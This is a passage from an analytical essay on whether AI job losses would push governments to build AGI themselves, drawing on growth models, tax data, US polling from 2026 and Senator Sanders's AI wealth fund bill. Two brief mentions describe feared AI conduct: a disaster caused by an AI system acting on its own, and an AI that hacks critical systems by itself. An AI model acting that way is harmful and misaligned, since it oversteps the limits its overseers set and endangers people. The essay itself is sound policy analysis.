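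The formula also treats every remaining task as a technical problem, but some bottlenecks are legal. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, doesn't yet include rules that could reserve work for human lawyers or judges, though its developers name such rules as a possible addition. AGI would not remove a legal bottleneck, but a legislature could do so by changing the law.

The argument fails if *s* is 1 or more. Unlimited output of a single task would then be enough to make total output unlimited, so a country could grow as rich as it liked by using narrow AI to do more of the tasks that machines already did well, without a special effort to automate the last tenth.

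The evidence favours a value of *s* below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, as an upper limit on *s*, because the estimates also pick up firms' decisions to automate more tasks. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000. Over that time, the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, as one would expect if cheap computing were a poor substitute for everything else. At *s* = 0.3, automating 90 per cent of tasks gives about 27*L* instead of 100*L*, and each further tenth automated still adds more than the last.

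### How large the payoff might be

Gains look modest while important bottlenecks remain. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did everything software now does, in unlimited quantity, output would rise by about 2 per cent at *s* = 0.5 and by less at 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work in unlimited quantity, and such work is a third of the economy, as they assume, output would rise by a little under a fifth at *s* = 0.3.

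Both calculations understate the gain because they leave out displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks. But the second assumes something close to AGI, and its result is still far below a hundredfold increase. A fifth of US output is more than $5 trillion a year, which would repay a very expensive programme. The much larger payoffs at the end of the curve require machines that can also rewire a house or calm a confused patient at night, and robots have spread far more slowly than chatbots.

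Over time, automation can also speed up research, leading to better machines that automate more work. Jones and Tonetti simulate two versions of this loop. If AI continues the pattern of past automation across American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in the simulation then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

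In the slower simulation, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3 per cent to people forever. This weakens the case that economics will push a government into action, because a finance minister couldn't tell from the statistics whether machines would ever take over the last tasks. The projections also depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti measured how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines' annual productivity growth and people's shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 for business as a whole.

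Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but make its dangers arrive sooner, because someone who breaks a single link, such as by hacking the financial system, can do enormous damage. So a government may well have a security reason to take charge of AI years before it has a good economic one.

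In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines what happens once AI can do the work that limits growth. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. If AGI exists and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output grows in step with computing power. People may keep much of the supplementary work permanently, so AGI could remove the limit on growth without taking every job. In his model, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

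How suddenly workers feel this depends on whether computing power or algorithms limit automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, firms adopt each breakthrough at once, and some workers suddenly lose income while those whose tasks machines can't yet do earn large premiums. The forecast depends on a visible shock, which only this second case would produce.

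Bottlenecks within a job can protect the person who does it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which overall quality is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one botched task spoils the whole product. Suppose a consultant divides her day equally between four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she gives it. If a machine takes over two of them at the same quality, she can spend twice as long on each of the others, and overall quality rises fourfold. Partial automation can therefore raise labour income, and measures of exposure that add up tasks will overstate displacement.

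Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even when the machines improve smoothly. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find something similar for work done in a sequence of steps. When AI can run several neighbouring steps in one chain, small improvements in its quality can produce disproportionate gains. The calm labour market of 2026 could therefore still change suddenly, but the same theory also allows for a long period in which AI makes the remaining workers more valuable and nobody sees a reason for an emergency response.

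### Why a government would act when companies already do

If AI has replaced paralegals and programmers, and safety inspections are now the bottleneck, inspections will become more expensive and some company will try to automate them. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the computing power, so the long-run reward is very large. Job losses therefore first strengthen the motive of private companies, and a government needs some further reason to build general AI itself.

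One such reason is that companies may automate the wrong things. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data both improves the machines already at work and helps machines take on new tasks. They find that markets generally get the direction of data accumulation wrong, and they work out how a planner would change it. But the usual remedy for such a problem is a subsidy or a rule about sharing data, which is very different from the government running a laboratory.

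Lost tax revenue is a more direct motive. The US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. According to official budget figures, about 49 per cent came from individual income tax, 35 per cent from payroll taxes and 11 per cent from corporate income tax. Individual income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so the share of revenue that depends on people being paid to work is less than the combined 84 per cent from individual income and payroll taxes. A reasonable guess is around two-thirds.

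A falling labour share could reduce tax revenue. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. If automation then cuts the workers' share to 40 while output stays at 100, the government collects 12 + 9 = 21, an eighth less, just as more people need support.

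AGI wouldn't fix the shortfall by itself. If it pushed the workers' share down to 10 and output didn't change, revenue would fall further, to 3 + 13.5 = 16.5, and output would have to grow by about 45 per cent to bring it back to 24. It might well grow by that much. But a government facing the first shortfall could more easily raise the tax on capital income from 15 to 20 per cent. That would bring in 12 + 12 = 24 straight away, without new technology or the risk that the programme fails.

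Taxing the companies that build AGI, or taking a public stake in them, would therefore meet the fiscal motive. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the gains through a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. In each case the government wants the money and has no particular need to direct the research.

The exception may be countries that have no frontier laboratory to tax. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how an AI company can put its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, which leaves little profit for other governments to tax. A country whose workers lose their jobs to American software might then lose the income tax they paid and get nothing in return. The fiscal case for a national AI project is strongest in these countries, but most lack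 the chips and researchers to carry one out.

### The intelligence curse and the AI complex

A government that has replaced its lost income tax with taxes on AI companies no longer depends on its workers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A state has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy when it is funded by their work, but it can manage without doing so when it is funded by a resource. Unlike the oil in a field, AI does not run out, so this source of funding would not be depleted.

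Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when ordinary countries come to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 per cent of revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies.

The comparison allows for different outcomes, as Drago and Laine's examples show. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000, between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Yet between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway did better than either because it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. A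 threat of revolt can also make an autocrat more generous, but Drago and Laine expect surveillance and autonomous drones to weaken that threat.

The intelligence curse does little to help forecast state control of AI. In Drago and Laine's default scenario, the laboratories become the new landlords of the economy, and states tax them. Drago and Laine expect calls for governments to centralise AI, which they oppose, but they expect a catastrophe to prompt those calls, such as a terrorist attack that used AI or a mass-casualty disaster caused by an AI system acting on its own. They don't list mass unemployment as a trigger. If anything, the curse weakens the pressure from displaced workers, because a state that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to listen to them.

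The history of oil also suggests that states tend to take ownership after the discovery. The American company Phillips found Norway's first big oil field in 1969, and the Norwegian parliament set up the state oil company Statoil three years later. By analogy, a government worried about its revenue would wait for a company to build AGI and then claim a share.

Carvalho explores a scenario in which governments and AI companies become much more closely entangled than that. It is a worst case, not the most likely future, but each step is plausible enough. Governments first free AI companies from restrictions on land use, energy and data. Then they put in public money, favour a few firms over their rivals and protect the leading models from spies, until the boundary between the industry and the security services disappears. He calls the result the "AI complex".

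He gives two reasons why governments won't slow AI down. They are competing with China, and rich countries have promised more in pensions and health care than they can pay for without faster growth. AI looks like the way to get that growth. When he wrote in January 2025, US federal debt was around $36 trillion, and the Treasury put the government's unfunded obligations over the next 75 years at another $79.5 trillion, 95 per cent of it for older people's pensions and health care.

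The need for faster growth is probably the best economic argument for heavy government involvement in building AGI, but it has little to do with job losses. A country with an ageing population and slow productivity growth would want technology to speed up its growth even if every worker kept their job.

In his account, job displacement matters mainly because it gives AI companies more power over the government. As income tax revenue falls and demand for welfare rises, the government has to make a deal with these companies to fund its basic functions, and they gain a say in its spending. This arrangement would be an AGI Manhattan Project only if the government were in charge. A finance minister who relies on a few companies for most of the budget might want to nationalise them, or might be afraid to try.

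Carvalho's account also depends on AGI being expensive. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, he thought it more likely that small organisations would be able to run AGI on their own computers. If they could, the leading companies would have much less power over governments, and a state would have less to seize.

### Many specialised systems instead of one general one

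All of this assumes that AGI is the way to remove the last bottlenecks. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, disputed that in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that developers can build, test and sell a separate system for each task people want done, such as translating a contract or designing a chip. Developing AI is also a set of tasks, including collecting data, choosing a design, training the system and checking the results. As developers automate these tasks, each new system becomes quicker and cheaper to create.

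Eventually the services would cover almost everything people do, including creating further services. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. Together the services would be as capable as any AGI, but no single service would need to be good at everything or pursue long-term goals of its own. A planning service, for example, could propose several ways to build a railway and then stop, leaving people to choose. Drexler thought a general agent would add little value to an economy that already had these services and would bring extra dangers, though he didn't claim that one was impossible.

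The task model is compatible with Drexler's picture. The share *b* rises whenever somebody automates another task, and the formula is the same whether one general system does it or a thousand specialised ones do. Automating the last tenth of tasks would still be worth a great deal of money, but many companies would each earn a small part of it. A Manhattan Project needs a definite goal that a government can concentrate its resources on, and in Drexler's picture there isn't one.

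The main reply is that general models have so far been the cheaper way to get specialised services. Developers used to train separate systems to translate, summarise and answer questions. Now they usually adapt one large language model or just give it instructions. They pay for the expensive training once, and skills learned on one kind of task can carry over to others. For example, Carvalho cites a finding that extra training on mathematics made a language model better at keeping track of the structure of a text.

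Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that a specialised system costs $10 million per task, while a general model costs $5 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each task. For 100 tasks, specialised systems would cost $1 billion and the general model $5.1 billion. For 1,000 tasks, specialised systems would cost $10 billion and the general model $6 billion. The last bottlenecks probably include thousands of unusual tasks too small to justify a specialised system for each, so the general model's advantage may be greatest where the payoff from automation is highest.

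Drexler's defenders can answer that a general model may still work inside a limited service. The same model may run both a tool that handles insurance claims and one that corrects computer code, and neither tool needs to do anything else. Much of what AI companies sell fits this description, although agents that take on whole projects fit it less well. On present evidence, Drexler was wrong about the cheapest way to build the services, but he may still be right that an economy doesn't need a single general agent to run them.

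The reply again gives a would-be Manhattan Project a clear goal, since training one very large model is a concentrated effort that a government could direct. It also gives the frontier laboratories a head start. A company that already has such a model can adapt it to the next bottleneck for a small fraction of what a newcomer would spend, so a government that only wanted the growth or the tax revenue would gain little by starting from scratch.

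## What workers and voters ask for when machines take jobs

If partial automation makes AGI more profitable, companies are the first to have a reason to build it, so whether job losses lead governments to build it may depend on pressure from voters. People who lose work to machines, or fear they will, could ask the government to slow or stop the technology, compensate workers, take part-ownership of the companies, or build AGI itself. Only the last would be a Manhattan Project, and it is by far the rarest demand. Earlier automation mostly made people angry at things other than the machines and led some to demand compensation. Americans in 2026 mainly want AI to slow down and workers to get help, although public ownership has become surprisingly popular.

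### How voters reacted to industrial robots

Donald Trump did better in 2016 in places where industry had been adopting robots. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared US local labour markets in *Political Machinery* and found this pattern even after allowing for competition from imports and the movement of jobs abroad. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

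*Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that voters who were more vulnerable to robot adoption were more likely to support the radical right. It used data on individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, because comparing places can't show whether the people who lost out were the ones who changed their votes. The researchers couldn't measure vulnerability from each person's current job, because someone who had lost factory work to a robot might now be driving a van. Instead, they estimated which jobs a similar person would probably have held before robots spread, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

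Radical-right parties mostly promise less immigration and more national control, and they propose little about robots. One possible explanation is that workers blame foreigners for losses that machines caused. If so, telling them about automation should change what they ask for. Baobao Zhang tested this with three survey experiments in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). Telling American workers about automation convinced them that it threatened jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

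In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) reported that most workers in Spain thought new technology at work was a good thing, but a minority was worried. They found little evidence that workers at risk wanted more compensation. Workers who worried about losing their jobs to technology were more inclined to want the government to slow it down.

In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) showed Americans invented news of layoffs with different causes, including new technology, bad management and outsourcing. Respondents could then choose no government action, payments to the workers or protection from imports. Support for government action generally rose, and most of the increase was in support for trade protection. Respondents weren't offered a public programme to build better machines, so the results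 don't rule out that some would have liked one. But the results do suggest that people favour familiar policies when jobs disappear, even policies that don't fit the cause very well.

Governments responded in much the same way. Trump put tariffs on steel, washing machines and many Chinese goods in 2018, and he tried to reduce immigration. In 2019 he also told federal agencies to prioritize AI research, but his stated reason was American leadership in technology, and he provided no new money. The European Parliament rejected a proposed robot tax in 2017. That same year, South Korea came about as close as any rich country to slowing the adoption of robots when it reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation.

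Workers with bargaining power have often tried to slow automation themselves. About 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024, demanding higher pay and a ban on automating the ports. Their 2025 contract bars fully automated equipment. Dockworkers want such limits to protect their jobs, and they have no obvious reason to want the government to develop better port machinery.

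### The automation commission of the 1960s

The United States had a national panic about automation in the early 1960s. Unemployment reached 7.1 per cent in May 1961, and President John F. Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep people employed while automation was replacing workers. Congress passed a retraining law in 1962 and a large tax cut in 1964. In August 1964 it created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, the IBM chairman Thomas Watson Jr. and the economist Robert Solow.

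The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work itself. It attributed high unemployment mainly to weak demand for goods and services. Nearly all the remedies it proposed were forms of compensation: a guaranteed minimum income, public jobs for people who couldn't find other work, more free education and a better system for matching workers to vacancies.

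Congress had also asked the commission where new technology could meet unmet needs. The commission, which was created because of fears about jobs, recommended more federal research on problems such as transport, pollution and health. It did not propose a crash programme to automate the work that people still did.

By the time the report came out, unemployment had fallen to about 4 per cent and the panic had faded. Congress never passed a guaranteed income, though the House approved a version for families with children in 1970. Public jobs programs came later, in the recessions of the 1970s, and employed more than 700,000 people at their peak in 1978.

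The government ran a crash programme throughout the automation panic, but it started the Apollo programme to compete with the Soviet Union, not because of lost jobs. Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing in May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. Unemployment also peaked in May 1961, and NASA's share of federal spending reached its highest level in 1966, the year of the commission's report.

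### What Americans wanted in 2026

Most Americans expect AI to take jobs, according to a May survey of 2,064 adults (CBS News, 2026), and CBS found the same over the previous year. If job losses will lead governments to build AGI in a Manhattan Project, these fears should produce some demand for the government to develop AI faster, or at least to develop it itself.

Very few people want AI to develop faster. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) draws on a February poll about the pace of AI, and Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on one from early in the year. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which included a similar question.

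| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too fast, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans holding that view. Half of the 1,502 registered voters in a separate September poll agreed, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor. Alex Bores, a politician who had made AI safety his cause, commissioned that poll for his new organisation. Even when Fox News gave voters staying ahead of countries like China as a reason to advance AI rapidly, in a December 2025 poll, only 2 in 10 chose that option, and 8 in 10 favoured developing AI carefully.

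Job losses worry people, but the worry leads them to want protection. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to protect workers as AI develops. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told them he worried most about losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks that run day and night. A government programme to build smarter trucks would make those losses more likely.

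In March, Blue Rose Research, whose work includes testing messages for the Democrats, asked people to choose between two priorities for the government. Helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited technology companies' profits, was the choice of 58 per cent, while 20 per cent chose incentives for those companies to outcompete the rest of the world. The second option came with a warning that it might eliminate American jobs, which probably reduced its support. But Trump voters also preferred the first, by 50 to 24 per cent, so the warning probably doesn't fully explain the result.

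When the same poll asked how the government should protect people from these job losses, 54 per cent of respondents chose creating well-paid jobs, 17 per cent direct income support and 15 per cent no intervention. This preference for work over cash makes the forecast slightly more plausible, because an AGI project would employ some people, as the original Manhattan Project did. But the jobs would go mainly to researchers, engineers and the builders of data centres, and the project would aim to create machines that could do everyone else's work. Public jobs in care, construction or education would be a much more natural way to meet this demand.

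Answers to questions about AI and jobs can be unreliable. In Blue Rose's survey, 56 per cent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 per cent were concerned about losing one for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since it includes losses caused by AI. Mentioning AI seems to make people more anxious, so differences of a few points in any of these polls don't mean much.

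People can also support several policies at once. For *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the polling firm Verasight let 1,000 adults choose as many of seven ideas as they liked.

| What people would ask policymakers to do | Support |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend | 39.9% |
| Provide free retraining | 37.3% |
| Make unemployment benefits easier to get | 36.3% |
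| Remove tax breaks for data centres | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan repayments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

Verasight's survey didn't offer publicly built AI as an option. But nearly all the popular options would compensate people, and more than twice as many respondents wanted to ban AI as wanted the government to leave it alone.

For now, politicians can disappoint these voters at little political risk. AI came last among the 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group and 29th of 39 in Blue Rose's ranking, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. A wave of layoffs could quickly raise its ranking. Voters would then care more about the policies they already prefer, most of which weigh against a crash programme.

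A politician could still try to sell a state programme as a way of keeping AI safe. Another Verasight survey, the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), found that 49 per cent of adults said the government should have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, while 15 per cent preferred the companies to have it. It also found that 81 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky system. These voters might accept a government takeover that promised safety, but they might be less happy if they learned that its purpose was to reach AGI as soon as possible. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

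### Ballots and lawsuits against AI

In November 2026, voters could act on their dislike of AI through local ballot measures. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states that proposed restrictions on building data centres. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are good evidence that Americans will restrict AI when they can, but weak evidence that lost jobs are the reason. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People may vote against a noisy data centre near their homes without having a view on AGI. The measures still matter to a government AGI programme, which would need sites for many data centres.

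On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit is mainly about the danger of AI rather than job losses. A court order against these companies wouldn't necessarily bind a federal programme, so a victory could in theory leave the government as the only developer, though the groups suing are unlikely to support that outcome.

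### Senator Sanders's plan to take half the stock

The most ambitious proposal to share the gains from AI came from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill from June 2026, would give a public fund half of every large AI company through newly issued shares, at no cost to the public.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $1,000 each. It would have to issue another 100 million and give them all to the fund. If the company's total value stayed at $100 billion, each share would be worth $500. An investor who had owned a tenth of the company would own a twentieth and would have lost $5 billion.

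The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that also runs other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. If a covered company later issued shares to new investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number to keep the public's stake at half.

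*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the fund's value from company valuations at the time. The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each person in the country. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing.

Getting $350 billion in cash would be difficult. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would most naturally come from dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a given class, so they would have to pay out about $700 billion in total, or 5 per cent of their combined value, each year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Companies that lose money or spend their profits on new data centres couldn't do this. Either the payments would be much smaller at first, or the government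 would have to press the companies to spend less on development and more on dividends.

The fund would also have power over the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allow. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass its own proposals.

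Under the bill, the commission must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties. Reaching AGI isn't among the goals, and Sanders said the public must be able to "slow it down". The commission also must not use its votes to coordinate competing companies. That rule would stop it from merging the frontier laboratories' work into the single effort an AGI Manhattan Project would need.

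Sanders has also backed a much more direct way to slow AI, a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported voter support for it. The best-known American advocate of public ownership of AI wants to stop companies from building the most powerful systems, so it would be odd to count support for his fund as support for a race to build them.

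Companies have proposed milder versions of the fund. OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, and Fortune (2026) reported estimates that companies might donate between 1 and 5 per cent of their stock. Such stakes would let the public share some of the profits while leaving the companies in charge. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the Sanders bill unlikely to become law under Republican control.

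### What the 69 per cent poll measured

Many news stories about the plan cite a June poll by Verasight in which 69 per cent of Americans supported it. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults. Half of them, 849 people, read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". In that half, 21 per cent strongly supported the idea and 48 per cent somewhat supported it.

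The other 841 people read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64 per cent supported the plan. The margin of error for each half is about 4 points, so the gap could be due to chance. His name made a bigger difference among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) put their support at 59 per cent without it and 48 per cent with it.

The survey covered US adults, including retired people and others without jobs, so we can't tell from it what workers in particular want. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the respondents correctly, but *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) and HCAMag's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* attributed the support to employees. Support was highest among people aged 18 to 29, with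 81 per cent in favour when the question didn't name Sanders.

The question also made support fairly easy. It had no "don't know" option, although the bill's text came out on the day the survey began and few respondents could have known much about it. It didn't mention that existing shareholders, including pension funds, would lose half of their holdings, or that investors might put less money into AI. Support would probably have been lower if the question had included these effects. Still, 69 per cent support for taking half of an industry's stock is remarkable, and only a large wording effect could reduce it to a small minority.

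Most of the people who wanted a share of AI were not asking their government to win a race. The question was about ownership, not about whether the government should direct research or try to reach AGI first. In the same survey, 47 per cent were very concerned about job losses, but only 25 per cent about the United States falling behind China.

### Calls for the government to run AI

A September poll came closer to testing the demand that the forecast depends on, by asking Democratic voters about public ownership and operation of various industries. The writer Chance Phillips commissioned it from the Center for Strategic Politics and described it in the People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026). A supermajority supported public ownership and operation for health care and the electricity grid, and a slight majority did for railways. For AI, far more supported it than opposed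 it.

Public operation would put the government in charge of building AI, so this is the best polling evidence for the forecast. But it covers only one party's voters, who are the most likely to think that AI is developing too fast. They may want public operation to slow AI down rather than to build AGI quickly. Phillips's version of the article for Jacobin, *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026), presented public ownership mainly as an answer to the cost of living.

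Phillips also pointed out that pollsters rarely ask about nationalising industries, because they mostly stick to policies that politicians are already discussing. Demand for a public AGI project might therefore look low partly because pollsters rarely ask about such ideas. The Republican-leaning pollster Cygnal offers some evidence against a large hidden demand. In *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection*, it found that voters drawn to socialism were thinking about housing, health care and corporate power, and were not asking for the government to own the economy.

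In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that the government should nationalise AI companies without paying their owners. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. Some readers had understood an earlier version of his argument as a call for a bailout, because France paid owners large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

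Ackerman argues for nationalising AI companies partly because he fears that AI will destroy white-collar work much as deindustrialisation destroyed factory work. But his main concern is sovereignty, because a few very rich men control what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction that is becoming part of the security state. He also condemns researchers who keep developing a technology that they think could kill everyone. A government that nationalised the companies for his reasons would have little cause to tell the researchers to work faster.

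### Whether part-ownership would lead to a state project

Defenders of the forecast can reply that voters don't need to ask for AGI. If job losses lead to public ownership, the government gets directors at the frontier laboratories and a financial interest in their success. A later president could use both to direct development, even if the original voters hadn't wanted that. Donald Kimball, who opposes the Sanders plan, raised a similar worry in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026), where he argued that ownership would give the state an incentive to make sure these companies never failed.

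Annual payments would give voters the same interest. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, and 83 per cent said no. If every American received $1,000 a year from AI companies, a politician who wanted to pause AI would have to explain to voters why their payments were shrinking. Public ownership could therefore weaken the demand to slow AI down.

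The Sanders bill might also lead the government to fund AI by making private money harder to raise. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company needs $10 billion from new investors to build a data centre worth the same amount. The new investors would want shares worth $10 billion, and the fund would receive another $10 billion worth for free. The company would now be worth $110 billion, leaving $90 billion for the earlier shareholders. The earlier private shareholders' stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion, so they would often prefer not to build. The bill bans the fund from rescuing failing companies, but Congress could vote separately to pay for the data centres.

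Job losses could lead to public money for AI in this way, though the government might also accept slower development. Governments' past conduct with other companies they owned suggests that their reason for taking the stake matters more than its size.

The United States government owned about 61 per cent of General Motors after the company's bankruptcy in 2009. The Treasury helped to choose a new board, but President Barack Obama said he had no interest in running the company, and managers decided which cars to build. The government wanted to save jobs and then sell its stake. It sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of about $11 billion on the whole rescue. When it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

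Owners who answer to workers have used their votes to protect jobs. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20 per cent of the votes at Volkswagen, and the company can't build or move a plant unless two-thirds of its supervisory board agrees. Half of the board's members represent workers. When managers wanted to close German factories in 2024, the state opposed them. The company and its unions eventually agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory redundancies. A labour representative on Sanders's commission would probably prefer this model to that of Los Alamos.

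Norway directed its oil industry much more actively. In the 1970s it gave the state company Statoil at least half of each new production licence and used the company to build Norwegian expertise. That supports the reply, because ownership gave the state the means to develop an industry. But in 1974 the government also recommended a moderate pace of extraction, because it feared that too much oil money too quickly would damage the rest of the economy. It used its control partly to extract oil more slowly than private companies would have liked.

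Governments have bought stakes in companies for security reasons and directed them towards urgent national goals. Britain bought 51 per cent of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, in 1914 to secure fuel for the Royal Navy, though it promised to leave ordinary business to the managers. In 2025 the US Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that it could expand. The department wanted to depend less on China and, like the British government, was not responding to unemployed workers.

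If voters won a stake to protect workers, a later government could still use it for other aims. Under the Sanders bill, however, that government would need Congress to lift the ban on coordinating rivals, and probably to change the commission's goals too. It would also need a reason to hurry strong enough to overcome voters who wanted AI to slow down. Job losses would then have helped the government get the stake, but its reason to hurry would have come from something else.

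## Whether rivalry between states is the stronger motive

Rivalry with another country is the most likely reason for a government to rush to build AGI. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and the best-known forecast of an AGI Manhattan Project depends on a similar fear of China. The argument from rivalry doesn't depend on job losses or automation, but both could add to the fear. Job losses could convince officials that AGI is close, and automation could strengthen a rival's economy and armed forces.

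### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner begins with AI becoming so capable that scientists, executives and officials can no longer deny that AGI is near. He compares this to the start of the covid pandemic, when the mayor of New York encouraged people to go to Broadway shows only weeks before the country shut down and Congress passed its relief package.

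Aschenbrenner expects officials then to realise that the technology could decide wars, persuaded by frightening demonstrations such as an AI that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems by itself. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s.

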